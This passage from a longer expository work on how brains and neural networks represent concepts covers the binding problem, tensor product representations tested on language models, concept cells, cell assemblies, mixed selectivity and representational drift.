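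In larger networks, the translation is useless as an explanation. Consider a neuron that fires when at least ten of its hundred inputs are active. Describing it with a separate rule for each set of ten inputs would take about 17 trillion rules. So many are needed because, as Farmer points out, typical classifier systems apply a threshold to each input separately, while neural networks usually add the inputs up first. If the rules' effects are added up too, a hundred rules are enough, each contributing a tenth of what the neuron needs to fire. But one such rule is of very little help in predicting when the neuron will fire. The translator has to choose between far too many rules that are clear individually and a manageable number that mean little on their own.

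In general, a proof of equivalence shows that every system of one kind has a counterpart of the other kind that behaves the same way. The proof compares whole systems, so it doesn't show whether their parts are equally readable. Even two classifier systems can perform equally well but differ in how readable their rules are, since 400 random rules solved the six-bit multiplexer as accurately as the eight neat ones.

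If a shared mathematical form made parts readable, an antibody would also be as easy to read as a rule. Farmer counts as connectionist any system whose variables interact only through a finite list of connections that can change over time. This includes networks of antibodies and of chemical reactions, both of which he translates into the same terms. *The Immune System, Adaptation, and Machine Learning* (Farmer, Packard and Perelson, 1986) had already explored the similarity between classifier systems and the immune system in detail. Farmer wanted to help researchers carry mathematical results from one field to another, and he warned that his descriptions left a great deal out. Davis hoped to combine the learning methods of the two fields. Equivalence is useful for both purposes, neither of which requires understanding the parts.

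### What both theories leave open

Neither theory explains what a newly learned unit stands for. An experimenter can list the stimuli that ignite an assembly or the situations in which a tag appears, but has to supply a name for what the unit represents. For classifier systems, this difficulty follows from the purpose of the design. According to Farmer, Holland wanted to avoid the brittleness of programs that rely on concepts written by people, so he let the system construct its own low-level representation. The resulting categories need not match any that people have named.

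It is also unclear how many parts make one concept. Huyck and Passmore give estimates of an assembly's size that differ by a factor of 10,000, and they do not think the evidence yet shows that assemblies underlie all concepts. They add that a neuron that responds to a stimulus does not necessarily contribute to perceiving it. The number of parts also depends on what each part can express. "Most of these five digits are 1" takes ten rules in Holland's notation, or one neuron-like unit that adds up its five inputs and fires if the total is at least 3. Exclusive-or takes two rules for the cases in which the output is on, but no single unit of that kind can compute it. The number of parts in a concept therefore depends on the choice of parts, just as whether a code is local depends on a prior choice.

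Finally, both theories need a way to combine active parts without mixing them up. If a bird and a striped caterpillar appear together, the frog's rules post "flying", "within reach" and "striped", the same three messages they post for a single wasp.

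## How active parts are kept apart: the binding problem

When the frog's rules describe a bird and a caterpillar in the same way as a wasp, they run into the *binding problem*, the problem of keeping track of which active parts belong together. The usual example is a system with one unit each for red, blue, square and circle. A red square next to a blue circle activates all four units, and so does a blue square next to a red circle. Someone who knows what every unit stands for, and which ones are active, still can't tell whether the square is red.

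We can tell what each active unit represents, but we can't predict the whole from the units, because the same units fit two different wholes. This problem arises only when there is more than one object. If "red" and "square" are the only active units, they can combine in only one way.

People sometimes assign a feature to the wrong object when they have too little time. *Solving the binding problem* (Roelfsema, 2023) describes an experiment in which Treisman and Schmidt briefly showed people a few coloured letters between two digits. The participants' main task was to report the digits, but they also reported the letters and their colours. They sometimes gave one letter the colour of another, for example reporting a brown T after seeing a blue T and a brown R. DALL·E 2, an early OpenAI program that generates images from text, made similar errors. When asked for a blue zebra and a red giraffe,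 it sometimes produced a red zebra and a blue giraffe.

### Why plain assemblies are not enough

The neuroscientist Christoph von der Malsburg (1981) raised the binding problem in *The Correlation Theory of Brain Function*, arguing that the standard theory of the brain has no way to express relations between active cells, such as the fact that two of them represent parts of the same object. Hebb's assemblies have this gap, as the merger in the seven-cell network showed. Milner's inhibition prevents the merger, but the network then can't represent both objects at the same moment.

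One remedy is to have a unit for each combination, such as "red square". The brain does this to some extent. Roelfsema mentions neurons that might respond only to red vertical lines, and calls such built-in combinations *base groupings*. But the number of combinations grows too fast for each to have its own unit. If objects vary in six properties, each with 100 possible values, covering the separate values takes 600 units, and covering the combinations takes a trillion, about ten times the number of neurons in a human brain. A unit for zebras can exist because zebras have a lot in common, but probably no one has a neuron for one particular zebra in one particular pose.

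The other remedies keep the units for separate features and add some further sign of which ones go together.

### Tags on messages

In a classifier system, the sign could be a tag. Messages about the bird might begin with 01 and messages about the caterpillar with 10. If the frog's rules copy the tag into the messages they post, the list will contain "flying" with tag 01, and "within reach" and "striped" with tag 10. For a single wasp, all three messages would have the same tag.

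Tagging helps only if later rules compare the tags, which is awkward in Holland's notation. Suppose a rule should respond when one object is both flying and within reach. Its two conditions must be met by messages with the same tag. Writing ## for the tag in both conditions won't work, because a flying bird and a caterpillar within reach would together satisfy the rule. The system needs a separate copy of the rule for each tag, or a richer notation in which a symbol can mean "the same tag as before".

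Something also has to assign the tags. The frog's detectors send one six-digit message for each object, so they sort the features by object before any rule applies, and the tags only preserve that sorting.

### Firing in step

Von der Malsburg proposed that brains use time as the tag. The neurons for "red" and "square" might fire together every 25 milliseconds, and the neurons for "blue" and "circle" might fire together at the same rate, but halfway between the others. All four would fire equally often over a second, so only the timing would show that the square is red. In his 1981 theory, correlated firing also quickly switches connections between a conducting and a non-conducting state, so a neuron can belong to one assembly now and to another a moment later.

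Wolf Singer, Charles Gray and their colleagues looked for such synchrony in the visual cortex of cats. In 1989, they reported that neurons fired in step more strongly when responding to one long bar of light than to two separate shorter bars. The neurons fired rhythmically in the *gamma* range, 30 to 80 cycles per second. The idea became popular, and Huyck and Passmore add synchronous firing to the defining features of a cell assembly.

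Shadlen and Movshon (1999), in *Synchrony Unbound*, objected that synchrony could at most signal that features belong together, and that the brain would first have to work out which ones do. Their example is a drawing of overlapping arrows, where two lines have the same colour and lie along the same path but belong to different arrows. A neuron in the first visual area responds to only a small part of the image, and at that scale the two lines look like one.

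They also asked how other neurons would use the signal. A neuron might detect synchrony by firing only when its inputs from "red" and "square" arrive together. But that neuron would be a "red square" unit, the kind of unit the theory was meant to make unnecessary.

Their third objection was that spikes (the brief pulses by which neurons signal) often coincide by chance. Suppose a neuron has ten inputs, each firing at random ten times a second, and responds when four spikes arrive within 5 milliseconds. Only about 1.4% of the input spikes will be followed by three others within that time, so the neuron will respond by accident about once a second, which is rare enough for synchrony to stand out. With 100 such inputs, the proportion rises to about 88%. Shadlen and Movshon estimated that a cortical neuron receives several hundred excitatory spikes for each one it sends, so almost every spike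 arrives in apparent synchrony with others.

Later experiments mostly went against synchrony. In one of Roelfsema's own studies, monkeys had to follow one curve with their attention and ignore another. Neurons in the first visual area synchronised only weakly, with correlations of about 0.01, and about equally whether they responded to the same curve or to different ones. In one of three monkeys, they didn't synchronise at all. *Does neuronal synchrony underlie visual feature grouping* (2005) reported a similar result from area MT, which processes motion. Synchrony between spikes there depended little on whether features belonged together. Gamma synchrony in the local electrical field could be significantly stronger for grouped features, but the difference was small compared with the variation between recording sites.

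Distance is also a problem for binding by synchrony. According to Roelfsema, gamma synchrony fades to nothing over a few millimetres of cortex, while the neurons that respond to a giraffe's head and legs can be centimetres apart. Synchrony may also make little difference to the neurons that receive the spikes. When Histed and Maunsell used light to stimulate neurons directly in the visual cortex of mice, the mice detected a given number of spikes equally well whether the spikes came in a 3-millisecond burst or over 100 milliseconds. Direct stimulation differs from normal vision, but the result is hard to reconcile with a code that depends on differences of a few milliseconds.

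### Firing faster

Roelfsema co-wrote a 1997 study that linked synchrony to what cats perceive, but by 2023 he had concluded that synchrony is unrelated to binding. In his view, the brain marks the features of one object by raising the firing rates of all the neurons that respond to them. For example, if the neurons for "red" and "square" rise to 40 spikes a second while those for "blue" and "circle" stay at 20, the square is red. On this account, the units' activity levels carry information that a list of active units leaves out.

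The increase in firing comes after the first response to an image and spreads through connections within and between brain areas. When a monkey traces a curve, the neurons that respond to the start of the curve increase their firing first, and those that respond to parts farther along do so later. People also take longer to decide whether two marks lie on the same object when the marks are farther apart.

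The best evidence that the later activity matters comes from an experiment by Kirchberger and colleagues, who switched off the first visual area of mice at different times. When they blocked the entire response, the mice were almost blind. When they blocked only the later part, the mice could still detect a striped patch on a grey background, but they couldn't tell a textured figure from a textured background. Because the experiment intervened on the activity, it is stronger evidence than a correlation between firing rates and perception. But it concerns only which parts of an image belong to one figure. Shadlen and Movshon treat matching a colour to a shape at a single place as a separate and probably easier problem, because neurons in visual areas already carry information about location.

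A high firing rate can also have other causes, such as a bright stimulus. Roelfsema answers that attention strongly affects some neurons in the first visual area and hardly affects others, so comparing the two groups can distinguish brightness from binding. An observer who recorded only one neuron couldn't make this comparison.

The main limitation is that only one object at a time can have the raised rate. That is enough for two objects, since the remaining features belong to the other one. If a green triangle joins the scene, marking the red square leaves "blue", "green", "circle" and "triangle" unsorted. Synchrony could in principle keep several objects apart at once. Roelfsema thinks the limit supports his account, because people in his experiments could trace only one curve at a time. He leaves open which connections make the increase spread to the right neurons, so Shadlen and Movshon's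 question of how the brain computes binding remains partly unanswered here too.

### Multiplying instead of adding

Artificial neural networks represent things as *vectors*, which are lists of numbers, and usually combine them by addition. Addition loses the information about which colour goes with which shape. Let red be (1, 0) and blue (0, 1), and let square be (1, 0) and circle (0, 1). Whether the scene contains a red square and a blue circle or a blue square and a red circle, the colours add up to (1, 1), and so do the shapes.

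Paul Smolensky's *tensor product representations*, which he set out in full in 1990, pair each item, or *filler*, with a *role*, which gives its place in the structure. The filler and role are both vectors, and their tensor product is a table of every number in the first multiplied by every number in the second. Here the colours can be the fillers and the shapes the roles, so each row of the table corresponds to a colour and each column to a shape. A red square gives [[1, 0], [0, 0]] and a blue circle gives [[0, 0], [0, 1]]. The whole scene is the sum of these two tables.

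| Scene | Colours added | Shapes added | Products added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red square, blue circle | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | [[1, 0], [0, 1]] |
| Blue square, red circle | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | [[0, 1], [1, 0]] |

Multiplying the table by the vector for "square" picks out the first column, which gives the square's colour. This step is called *unbinding*. The column is (1, 0), or red, in the first scene and (0, 1), or blue, in the second.

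With such simple vectors, each cell of the table is a unit for one combination, and the number of cells grows as fast as before. The method becomes more useful when the vectors are distributed. Let red and square both be (1, 1), and blue and circle both (1, −1). A red square alone now puts a 1 in all four cells, so no cell stands for a combination. The two scenes become [[2, 0], [0, 2]] and [[2, 0], [0, −2]], and unbinding still gives the right colour after halving the result. With 100 colours and 100 shapes, simple vectors would need a table of 10,000 cells, but distributed vectors of 20 numbers each need only 400. The smaller table loses some accuracy. Unbinding is exact if no role vector is a weighted sum of the others, but 100 shape vectors of 20 numbers each cannot meet this condition. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) note in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*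 that unbinding can still work well in practice.

The choice of roles matters too. Suppose the scene contains a large red square and a small blue square. If shapes are the roles for both colour and size, "square" is paired with red, blue, large and small, and it is again unclear which colour goes with which size. Roles such as "first object" and "second object" would keep the two squares apart, as the tags 01 and 10 do.

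### Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge

The philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn made binding part of a general argument against neural networks as theories of the mind. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), they pointed out that anyone who can understand "John loves Mary" can also understand "Mary loves John". Their explanation was that both thoughts contain the same three parts, each part means the same in both, and mental processes respond to how the parts are arranged.

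A set of active units for "John", "loves" and "Mary" fits both "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John". A network could distinguish the two thoughts by having separate units for "John as lover" and "John as beloved", but these units would have nothing in common, so a network could easily have one without the other. It would then be a coincidence that people who can think one thought can always think the other. Fodor and Pylyshyn concluded that a network without recurring constituents fails to explain why these abilities go together, while a network with them is merely one way of building a symbol system.

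Smolensky looked for a position between these two. In an early reply, he imagined taking the activity pattern for a cup with coffee and subtracting the pattern for a cup without coffee. The remainder represents coffee in a cup, and coffee in a can would leave a somewhat different remainder, so constituents of this kind recur only approximately. With tensor products, he could make a constituent recur exactly. The pattern for "John loves Mary" contains John's vector multiplied by the vector for the lover's role, and the pattern for "Mary loves John" contains the same John vector multiplied by the vector for the beloved's role.

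Fodor and Brian McLaughlin answered in 1990 that such constituents aren't there. The written sentence "John loves Mary" physically contains the word "John", but once the products have been added up, no part of the table is "John". They argued that an absent constituent can't cause anything. The disagreement is therefore partly about what counts as a part. If a part must occupy its own place, Fodor and McLaughlin are right about tensor products. But if a constituent counts as a part whenever changing it inside the sum produces the matching change in behaviour, an experiment can test whether a network has it.

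### Tests on language models

McCoy and colleagues, who include Smolensky, ran such experiments on networks not designed to use tensor products. In their method, DISCOVER, they first guess the fillers and roles, then train a simple tensor-product model to approximate the vectors inside the network. The model can also stretch, rotate and shift its result. Finally, they replace the network's vectors with the approximations and check whether the rest of the network still gives the right output.

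The first tests used small networks that copied, reversed or interleaved lists of up to six letters. The best roles gave each letter's position counted from both ends of the list. With these roles, the imitations led to completely correct outputs at least 97% of the time on average for every type of network and task. Imitations that gave every letter the same role, and so recorded only which letters were present, failed on these tasks but worked for networks trained to sort letters alphabetically, where the original order doesn't matter.

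The largest test used GPT-OSS, an OpenAI language model with public weights, on six tasks in arithmetic, logic, code and English grammar. McCoy and colleagues replaced the model's vectors for the varying parts of the input at every layer. When the roles suited the task, accuracy stayed within 2.4 percentage points of the unmodified model's.

They also edited the vectors. To move "polite" from the tourists to the economists in "The economists stopped the polite tourists", they subtracted the product of "polite" and the role of object adjective, then added the product of "polite" and the role of subject adjective. GPT-OSS then behaved as if the economists were polite. The table shows how often several such edits produced the intended output.

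| Edit | Success |
|---|---|
| Move an adjective from the object to the subject | 98.0% |
| Move a prepositional phrase in the same way | 89.2% |
| Swap two numbers in an arithmetic expression | 97.8% |
| Move a letter from one list to another in Python code | 95.0% |
| Change which variable a function uses | 96% |
| Average over all 31 types of edit | 90.3% |

These results count against Fodor and McLaughlin's claim that constituents inside a sum can't have effects. They don't yet show that the constituents recur, since the network might have stored "polite economists" and "polite tourists" as unrelated items. To test this, McCoy and colleagues trained DISCOVER without certain pairs, such as the letter C in third place, and then tested it on those pairs. If the network had an unrelated vector for each pair, DISCOVER could match the missing letters to their places only by chance, and with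 three missing pairs it would be right one time in six. It did clearly better than chance for nearly all the networks. The exceptions were one type of small network on the interleaving task and GPT-OSS on arithmetic.

The edits fail about one time in ten, and McCoy and colleagues take this as support for Smolensky's view that networks only approximate symbol systems. They found another sign of this when they trained a separate network to reconstruct complex sentences from the vectors that language models produce for the final full stop. For one layer of GPT-OSS, the network got 71% of the sentences exactly right from the model's own vectors but 96% from DISCOVER's imitations of them. They explain the difference by saying that the imitations are a cleaner version of a structure that the model realises imperfectly. DISCOVER also has an advantage because it builds each imitation from the actual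 words of the sentence, so it can't have lost any of them.

The method requires experimenters to propose the roles, and a successful imitation may contain distinctions that the network doesn't make. The method also doesn't show how a network produces these vectors, and the test sentences came from a narrow set of patterns. A systematic code doesn't guarantee systematic behaviour either. In a 2020 study by Kim and Linzen, networks whose training data contained "hedgehog" only as the subject of sentences often made mistakes when it was the object. McCoy and colleagues suggest that a network may develop systematic vectors only for the combinations in its training data.

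### What a list of parts leaves out

For the letter networks, a complete list of pairs would have 546 entries, one for each of 26 letters in each of 21 positions. The tensor-product account is shorter, with 26 vectors for letters and 21 for positions. It multiplies each letter's vector by its position's vector, adds the results and applies one fixed transformation. It also predicts pairs that nobody has examined.

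The rule for combining the 47 vectors isn't in any of them, and knowing what each vector stands for doesn't reveal it. Two networks can use the same letters but different roles. For example, networks that copied lists were generally easier to imitate with positions counted from the left, and networks that reversed lists with positions counted from the right. An explanation by parts therefore has to include how the system combines the parts, as well as what each one stands for. Researchers also have to measure whatever carries the combination. Counting spikes over a second would miss a code based on timing, and recording only which neurons are on or off would miss one based on raised firing rates.

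Information about how parts are combined may not be stored in the same place as the parts. When McCoy and colleagues edited only the vectors for the word they were changing, replacing the word worked almost as well as before, but moving it to a new role worked much less often. In GPT-OSS, a word's identity is fairly local, while its role is spread over the vectors for other words too.

Von der Malsburg later treated the relations between cells as part of the coding unit itself. In *Concerning the Neuronal Code* (2018), he proposed that the brain's code consists of structured network fragments that form through self-organisation. A list of these fragments would have to include their internal connections as well as their active cells.

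## Evidence from brains: single cells, assemblies and whole populations

Neuroscientists have defended three units for explaining what a brain represents: the single selective neuron, the cell assembly, and the whole population of neurons in an area. There is good evidence for each, but it comes mostly from different species, brain areas and methods, so experiments have seldom compared all three directly.

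Horace Barlow's *Single Units and Sensation* (1972) is the best-known defence of the single neuron. Barlow thought that sensory systems represent a stimulus as completely as possible with as few active neurons as possible. Each high-level neuron responds to a pattern of events about as complex as what a word stands for, and a high firing rate means high certainty that the pattern is present. (In Roelfsema's account of binding, a raised rate means something else.)

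Huyck and Passmore cite Barlow for the grandmother cell, but he wrote that perception corresponds to the activity of a small selection of neurons, not a single one. Quian Quiroga recounts in *Gnostic cells in the 21st century* that Barlow called these "cardinal" cells, in contrast to the single "pontifical" neuron William James had proposed earlier. If Barlow is right, each active neuron contributes part of a perception, and a researcher could learn what the neurons represent one at a time.

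In *Barlow versus Hebb*, Eichenbaum (2018) argued for treating Hebb's assembly as the unit instead. Neurons in many areas respond to mixtures of features, and these mixtures change with the demands of the task, so a fixed label for each neuron will often be wrong. Supporters of the *population doctrine* go further and take the joint activity of all the neurons in an area as the unit. They hold that a single neuron gives only a partial view of that activity, and that the neurons may not form separate groups.

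### Neurons that respond to one person

The most famous evidence for selective cells comes from eight patients with severe epilepsy. Their doctors had implanted electrodes to find the source of the seizures, and Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues used the same electrodes to record from the medial temporal lobe, a region that includes the hippocampus and is important for memory (*Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, 2005). They showed each patient about 94 pictures of famous people, landmarks, animals and objects. Later the same day, they showed three to eight different pictures of each person or thing that had produced a response.

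They recorded 993 signals, 343 from single neurons and the rest from small clusters that the electrodes couldn't separate. Of these, 132 responded to at least one picture, and on average they responded to only 2.8% of the pictures. Fifty-one responded to different views of the same person or thing.

In one patient, a neuron tested with 87 pictures responded to all seven photographs that showed the actress Jennifer Aniston by herself. It fired an average of 4.85 spikes between 300 and 600 milliseconds after one of these photographs appeared, and was otherwise almost silent. A neuron in a second patient responded to photographs of Halle Berry, a drawing of her, pictures of her dressed as Catwoman, and her written name. In a third patient, a cluster of neurons responded to the Sydney Opera House and also to the Baha'i Temple, which the patient mistook for the Opera House, so the response apparently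 depended on which building the patient thought it was.

People now call such neurons *concept cells*. According to *Single-cell recordings in the human medial temporal lobe*, researchers can tell from these cells' activity who is in a picture, but generally not which picture of that person it is. The person's name therefore describes what such a cell responds to much better than any visual detail does.

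### Why one response does not mean one cell

The patient probably had more than one neuron for Jennifer Aniston. If each of the 94 people or things in the first session had only one neuron among the roughly one billion in the medial temporal lobes, a session that recorded from 47 neurons would have about four chances in a million of including any of those cells. Yet Quian Quiroga and colleagues found 132 responsive signals in 21 sessions.

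The few pictures that a patient has time to see also say little about what else a neuron responds to. Waydo, Kraskov and colleagues, in *Sparse Representation in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe*, worked this out with Bayes' rule. If a neuron responds to s of S pictures, and every value of its true response rate a was equally likely beforehand, then the probability density of a is proportional to

a^s · (1 − a)^(S − s).

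For a neuron that responds to one picture in 100, the most likely value of a is 1%. If a person recognises 10,000 things, about 100 of them would then activate this neuron, and a set of 100 pictures would typically include just one of those.

Waydo and colleagues extended the method to whole sessions, including neurons that responded to nothing, and applied it to 1,425 recorded signals from 11 patients. Using a strict definition of a response, their best estimate was that a neuron responds to 0.54% of things. If a person recognises 10,000 to 30,000 things, each neuron responds to 50 to 150 of them, and each thing activates about five million neurons.

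The code is still sparse enough to read from very few cells. If neurons respond independently, as Waydo and colleagues assume, then on average between 0.3 and 0.9 things activate two particular neurons by chance. With a third neuron, the average falls below 0.01. Hinton and colleagues described this kind of intersection between the sets of things that activate each neuron, and here the sets are so small that two or three are enough.

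These estimates also assume that all neurons are equally selective, which is doubtful. At 0.54%, a typical session should have had about 16 responsive neurons, but the average was about 8. The average number of pictures that produced a response was 16.4, close to the predicted 17.9. So fewer neurons responded than expected, and each responded to more pictures. Waydo and colleagues add that electrodes miss neurons that never fire during a session, which would make the true code sparser. They also consider that the neurons might signal recent or familiar things. In that case a neuron might respond to only one or a few of the hundreds of things the memory system is tracking, but each thing would still activate millions of neurons.

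The labels are only approximate. Eight of the 51 selective signals responded to two people, or to a person and an object. The label "Jennifer Aniston" is too broad for the Aniston neuron, which did not respond to pictures of her with Brad Pitt. It is also too narrow, because the neuron did respond to Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in *Friends*, according to *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition*.

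The label can also depend on the task. Bausch, Niediek and colleagues studied 61 concept neurons in 12 patients who compared pictures (*Concept neurons in the human medial temporal lobe flexibly represent abstract relations*, 2021). Thirty-three of the neurons also responded, after a delay, to other pictures when the patient had to compare them with the neuron's usual concept. If the Aniston neuron behaved this way, its activity could mean that the patient was thinking about Aniston while looking at someone else.

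Some researchers still argue that single cells represent concepts. *An extension of the localist representation theory* cites a neuron that responded to pictures of Oprah Winfrey and to her written and spoken name. The neuron also responded, less strongly, to Whoopi Goldberg. This is good evidence that an observer can get information from one neuron, even if five million others respond the same way. But it doesn't show that the neuron represents only Winfrey, or that the patient needs it to recognise her.

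Readable single cells are also more common in some brain regions than in others. Waydo and colleagues contrast their estimate with a region of the monkey's temporal cortex, where neurons responded to about a third of the stimuli. Even within the human hippocampus, how readable single cells are depends on what one tries to read from them. *Distributed Temporal Coding of Visual Memory Categories in Human Hippocampal Neurons*, a 2025 study of 721 neurons from 24 people, found that information about five broad categories of picture was spread over many neurons, each of which contributed only at certain moments. This is compatible with concept cells, since a code can use few neurons to represent a particular person and many more to represent a category.

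### Detecting an assembly

To find an assembly in a recording, one has to show that its neurons fire together more than their shared response to events explains.

Harris, Csicsvari and colleagues (2003), in *Organization of cell assemblies in the hippocampus*, did this with rats that were searching for food or walking along a track. Many neurons in the rat hippocampus are *place cells*, which fire mainly when the animal is in a particular place. The researchers predicted each neuron's firing from the rat's location, then checked whether the activity of other neurons improved the prediction. Their formula was

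predicted rate = rate for the location × g(h),

where h is a weighted sum of the other neurons' recent activity. If h is positive, g(h) is 1 + h, and if h is negative, it is e^h. Suppose a neuron normally fires 5 times a second at a certain spot. If the other neurons give h = 0.6, the predicted rate rises to 8. If they give h = −0.7, it falls to about 2.5. The researchers fitted the weights on one part of the recording and tested them on another, so that chance coincidences wouldn't count as success.

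The animal's location helped to predict the firing of 189 out of 200 neurons, and adding the activity of other neurons improved the prediction for 185 of those 189. The improvement was usually greatest when the researchers counted activity within 10 to 30 milliseconds. Place cells also fire at particular points in a slow brain rhythm, which could have made them fire together. Adding this rhythm improved the prediction from location for 89 neurons, and the activity of other neurons improved it further for 79 of these.

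This is strong evidence for coordinated groups, but not yet for Hebb's assemblies. An unrecorded group of neurons could have driven the rat's place cells, as one light receptor drove cells 8, 9 and 10 in the earlier example. Harris and colleagues pointed out that outside events would need implausibly precise timing to produce the pattern, but shared input from elsewhere in the brain could still explain it.

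The groups were also much briefer than Hebb expected. Harris and colleagues describe coalitions that last about 25 milliseconds, not half a second or more. Buzsáki (2010), in *Neural Syntax*, saw this as a conceptual difficulty that better recordings had revealed, because researchers must decide how large an assembly is and how long it lasts before they can look for one.

### Recalling an ensemble with two cells

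Researchers can use *optogenetics* to activate a few cells and see whether these activate the rest. They give neurons a gene for a light-sensitive protein, so that light makes them fire. With holographic patterns of laser light, they can activate chosen neurons without affecting their neighbours, while filming the activity of the others with a fluorescent dye or protein that brightens when a neuron fires.

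Carrillo-Reid, Yang and colleagues (2016), in *Imprinting and recalling cortical ensembles*, used this method to create new groups by repeatedly activating chosen neurons together in the visual cortex of awake mice. Afterwards, the neurons sometimes fired together spontaneously, and stimulating a single cell could reactivate the whole group. The neurons remained active together on consecutive days. This is close to a direct test of Hebb's idea, because the experimenters chose which neurons would fire together.

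*Controlling Visually Guided Behavior by Holographic Recalling of Cortical Ensembles* (Carrillo-Reid, Han and colleagues, 2019) tested whether such groups affect behaviour. Thirsty mice learned to lick for water when they saw stripes moving in one direction (the "go" stimulus) and not to lick when they saw stripes at right angles to these. Trained mice were almost perfect at normal contrast but did worse when the stripes were faint.

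To find the groups, the researchers listed which neurons were active in each frame of about 200 milliseconds and looked for frames with similar lists. If two frames have six active neurons each and share two of them, their similarity is 2/6, or 0.33. The average similarity between frames from the go ensemble was 0.35, compared with 0.04 between those frames and the frames for the other stimulus. A go ensemble had about 14 neurons within the microscope's view, but only 6.5 neurons on average were active during a go stimulus, so some of the ensemble's members were usually inactive even when the mouse performed well.

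A statistical model then identified the neurons whose activity best predicted the rest of the ensemble. When the stripes were faint, stimulating two of these neurons reactivated the whole ensemble and improved the mouse's performance. Even with no stripes, stimulating two of these neurons could make the mouse lick, as long as the ensemble became active. The go ensemble was also active when mice wrongly licked at the other stimulus.

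Stimulating the two neurons had this effect on behaviour only when the ensemble became active, so it is hard to attribute the licking to those two neurons alone. The experiment is therefore better evidence for the assembly than for the single cell, even though the experimenters stimulated only two cells.

The evidence that mice need the ensemble is weaker. Carrillo-Reid and colleagues disrupted the ensemble by activating unrelated neurons, and the mice performed worse. But the extra activity might have interfered with the mice's decisions in other ways, so the result doesn't establish that they depend on those 14 neurons. The experiment also doesn't show whether the ensemble stays active on its own after the stimulus, which Huyck and Passmore require of a true assembly. *Neuronal ensembles* (2024), a review that presents such groups as building blocks of neural circuits, requires only recurring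 patterns of coordinated activity.

### Reactivating the cells of a memory

*Neuronal ensembles in memory processes* (Carrillo-Reid, 2021) distinguishes an ensemble, a group of neurons that are active together, from an *engram*, the physical trace a memory leaves in the brain. Researchers look for an engram by labelling the neurons that are active while an animal learns something.

Xu Liu, Steve Ramirez and colleagues reported the classic experiment in 2012. They used genetically modified mice in which recently active neurons in part of the hippocampus produced a light-sensitive protein, but only while a certain drug was absent from the diet. They withdrew the drug, gave the mice electric shocks in one box, and then restored the drug to stop further labelling. Later they put the mice in a different box, which they had no reason to fear. When light activated the labelled neurons, the mice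 froze, as frightened mice do. Mice whose neurons had been labelled in a box without shocks did not freeze.

The comparison with the harmless box shows that the choice of neurons matters, and that light in the hippocampus isn't frightening in itself. But the light drove all the labelled neurons directly, so they didn't need to excite one another. They could have been separate cells, each with its own small effect on fear. Freezing also doesn't show whether the mouse remembered the box and the shock or just felt afraid.

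A wiring diagram can show whether neurons that work together are also connected. In 2025, the MICrONS project published a map of the connections in about a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, along with recordings of many of the same neurons responding to videos. Neurons with similar responses were more likely to be connected. Hebb's postulate predicts this pattern, but a developmental process that connects similar neurons before the animal has seen anything would also produce it. The finding also concerns only pairs of neurons, so it doesn't show that activity in part of a group can arouse the rest.

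### Information in the whole population

A neuron has *mixed selectivity* if its response depends on a combination of things, such as what an animal has seen and what task it has to do. Mattia Rigotti and colleagues made the idea prominent in 2013 with an analysis of neurons in the monkey prefrontal cortex, an area important for planning and flexible behaviour. The monkeys had to remember two pictures and their order, and the type of memory test varied. Even after the researchers removed individual neurons' selectivity for the details of the task, they could still work out those details from the activity of the population. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites this result as a warning that studying neurons one by one can miss how an area is organised.

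The mixing matters most when it is nonlinear. If a neuron fires 2 times a second for iced tea, 4 for hot tea, 6 for iced coffee and 8 for hot coffee, then heat always adds 2 and coffee always adds 4. This mixture is linear, so it gives another neuron nothing that separate "hot" and "coffee" neurons couldn't. A neuron that fires only for hot coffee is nonlinear, because heat changes its firing only if the drink is coffee.

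One such neuron is enough to solve the earlier problem of the sold-out signal, which had to be on only for hot tea and iced coffee. If "hot" and "coffee" each have a weight of 1 and the hot-coffee neuron has a weight of −2, the total is 1 for hot tea and iced coffee and 0 for the other two drinks. A threshold of 0.5 then separates the two pairs. Later neurons can pick out many such combinations by adding weighted inputs from a population with many different nonlinear mixtures. In Rigotti and colleagues' data, the variety of combinations that could be separated this way shrank on trials where the monkeys made errors, which suggests that the monkeys used that variety.

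*New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches* reports that researchers have rarely found purely linear mixing in real neurons. The review also argues that the proportions of the mixture vary continuously from cell to cell, so neurons don't fall into distinct categories. If so, there are no natural groups of cells to list.

A neuron with mixed selectivity can still be interpreted in some cases. In *A distributed and efficient population code of mixed selectivity neurons*, mice had to combine an earlier cue with a later one to decide where to go. Neurons with mixed selectivity were on average about six times as active for one of the four cue combinations as for the others. A short phrase that names both cues can describe such a neuron. It is harder to interpret than a neuron that responds to a single cue, but much easier than one that responds to an arbitrary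 mixture.

Populations can also hold information for longer than any of their neurons. *Distinct hippocampal-prefrontal neural assemblies coordinate memory encoding, maintenance, and recall* describes rats that had to remember, over a delay, which of two options they had sampled. The prefrontal population carried this information throughout the delay, although individual neurons fired only briefly. Hebb's assemblies can also explain this, because activity in a lattice moves from one pathway to another. The finding is therefore stronger evidence against single-cell explanations than it is for populations over assemblies.

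The same goes for much of the evidence that Eichenbaum used. Mixed selectivity and changing responses are reasons to study many neurons at once, but a population analysis can succeed even if the neurons include no group whose members excite each other.

Population studies are limited too, because extracting information from a thousand neurons with a computer doesn't show that any other neuron extracts it. Hu and colleagues distinguish information that researchers can decode from information that the brain uses. They cite a study of human vision in which researchers could decode an object's category from many brain areas, but only some of those areas predicted how people categorised it.

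Hu and colleagues describe an experiment in which mice planned a movement and waited before making it. Neural activity in an area of both hemispheres predicted the movement. When the experimenters briefly silenced that area in one hemisphere, its activity soon returned to the right pattern. When they silenced both sides, the activity didn't recover before the delay ended. One side had evidently restored the other, which is pattern completion on the scale of whole brain areas. The experimenters could establish this by intervening, without knowing what any single neuron stood for.

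### When the cells change but the behaviour does not

Over days and weeks, the neurons that respond to something may change although the animal's behaviour stays the same. This is called *representational drift*. Each explanation so far has treated those neurons as fixed.

In a 2013 study, Yaniv Ziv and colleagues filmed neurons in the hippocampus of mice that ran along a familiar track over several weeks. The sets of place cells on any two days shared only about 15% to 25% of their members. In 2017, Laura Driscoll and colleagues reported a similar change in the parietal cortex of mice that had already learned to navigate a virtual maze. Over weeks, many neurons stopped responding to the part of the task they had once responded to, and others started responding.

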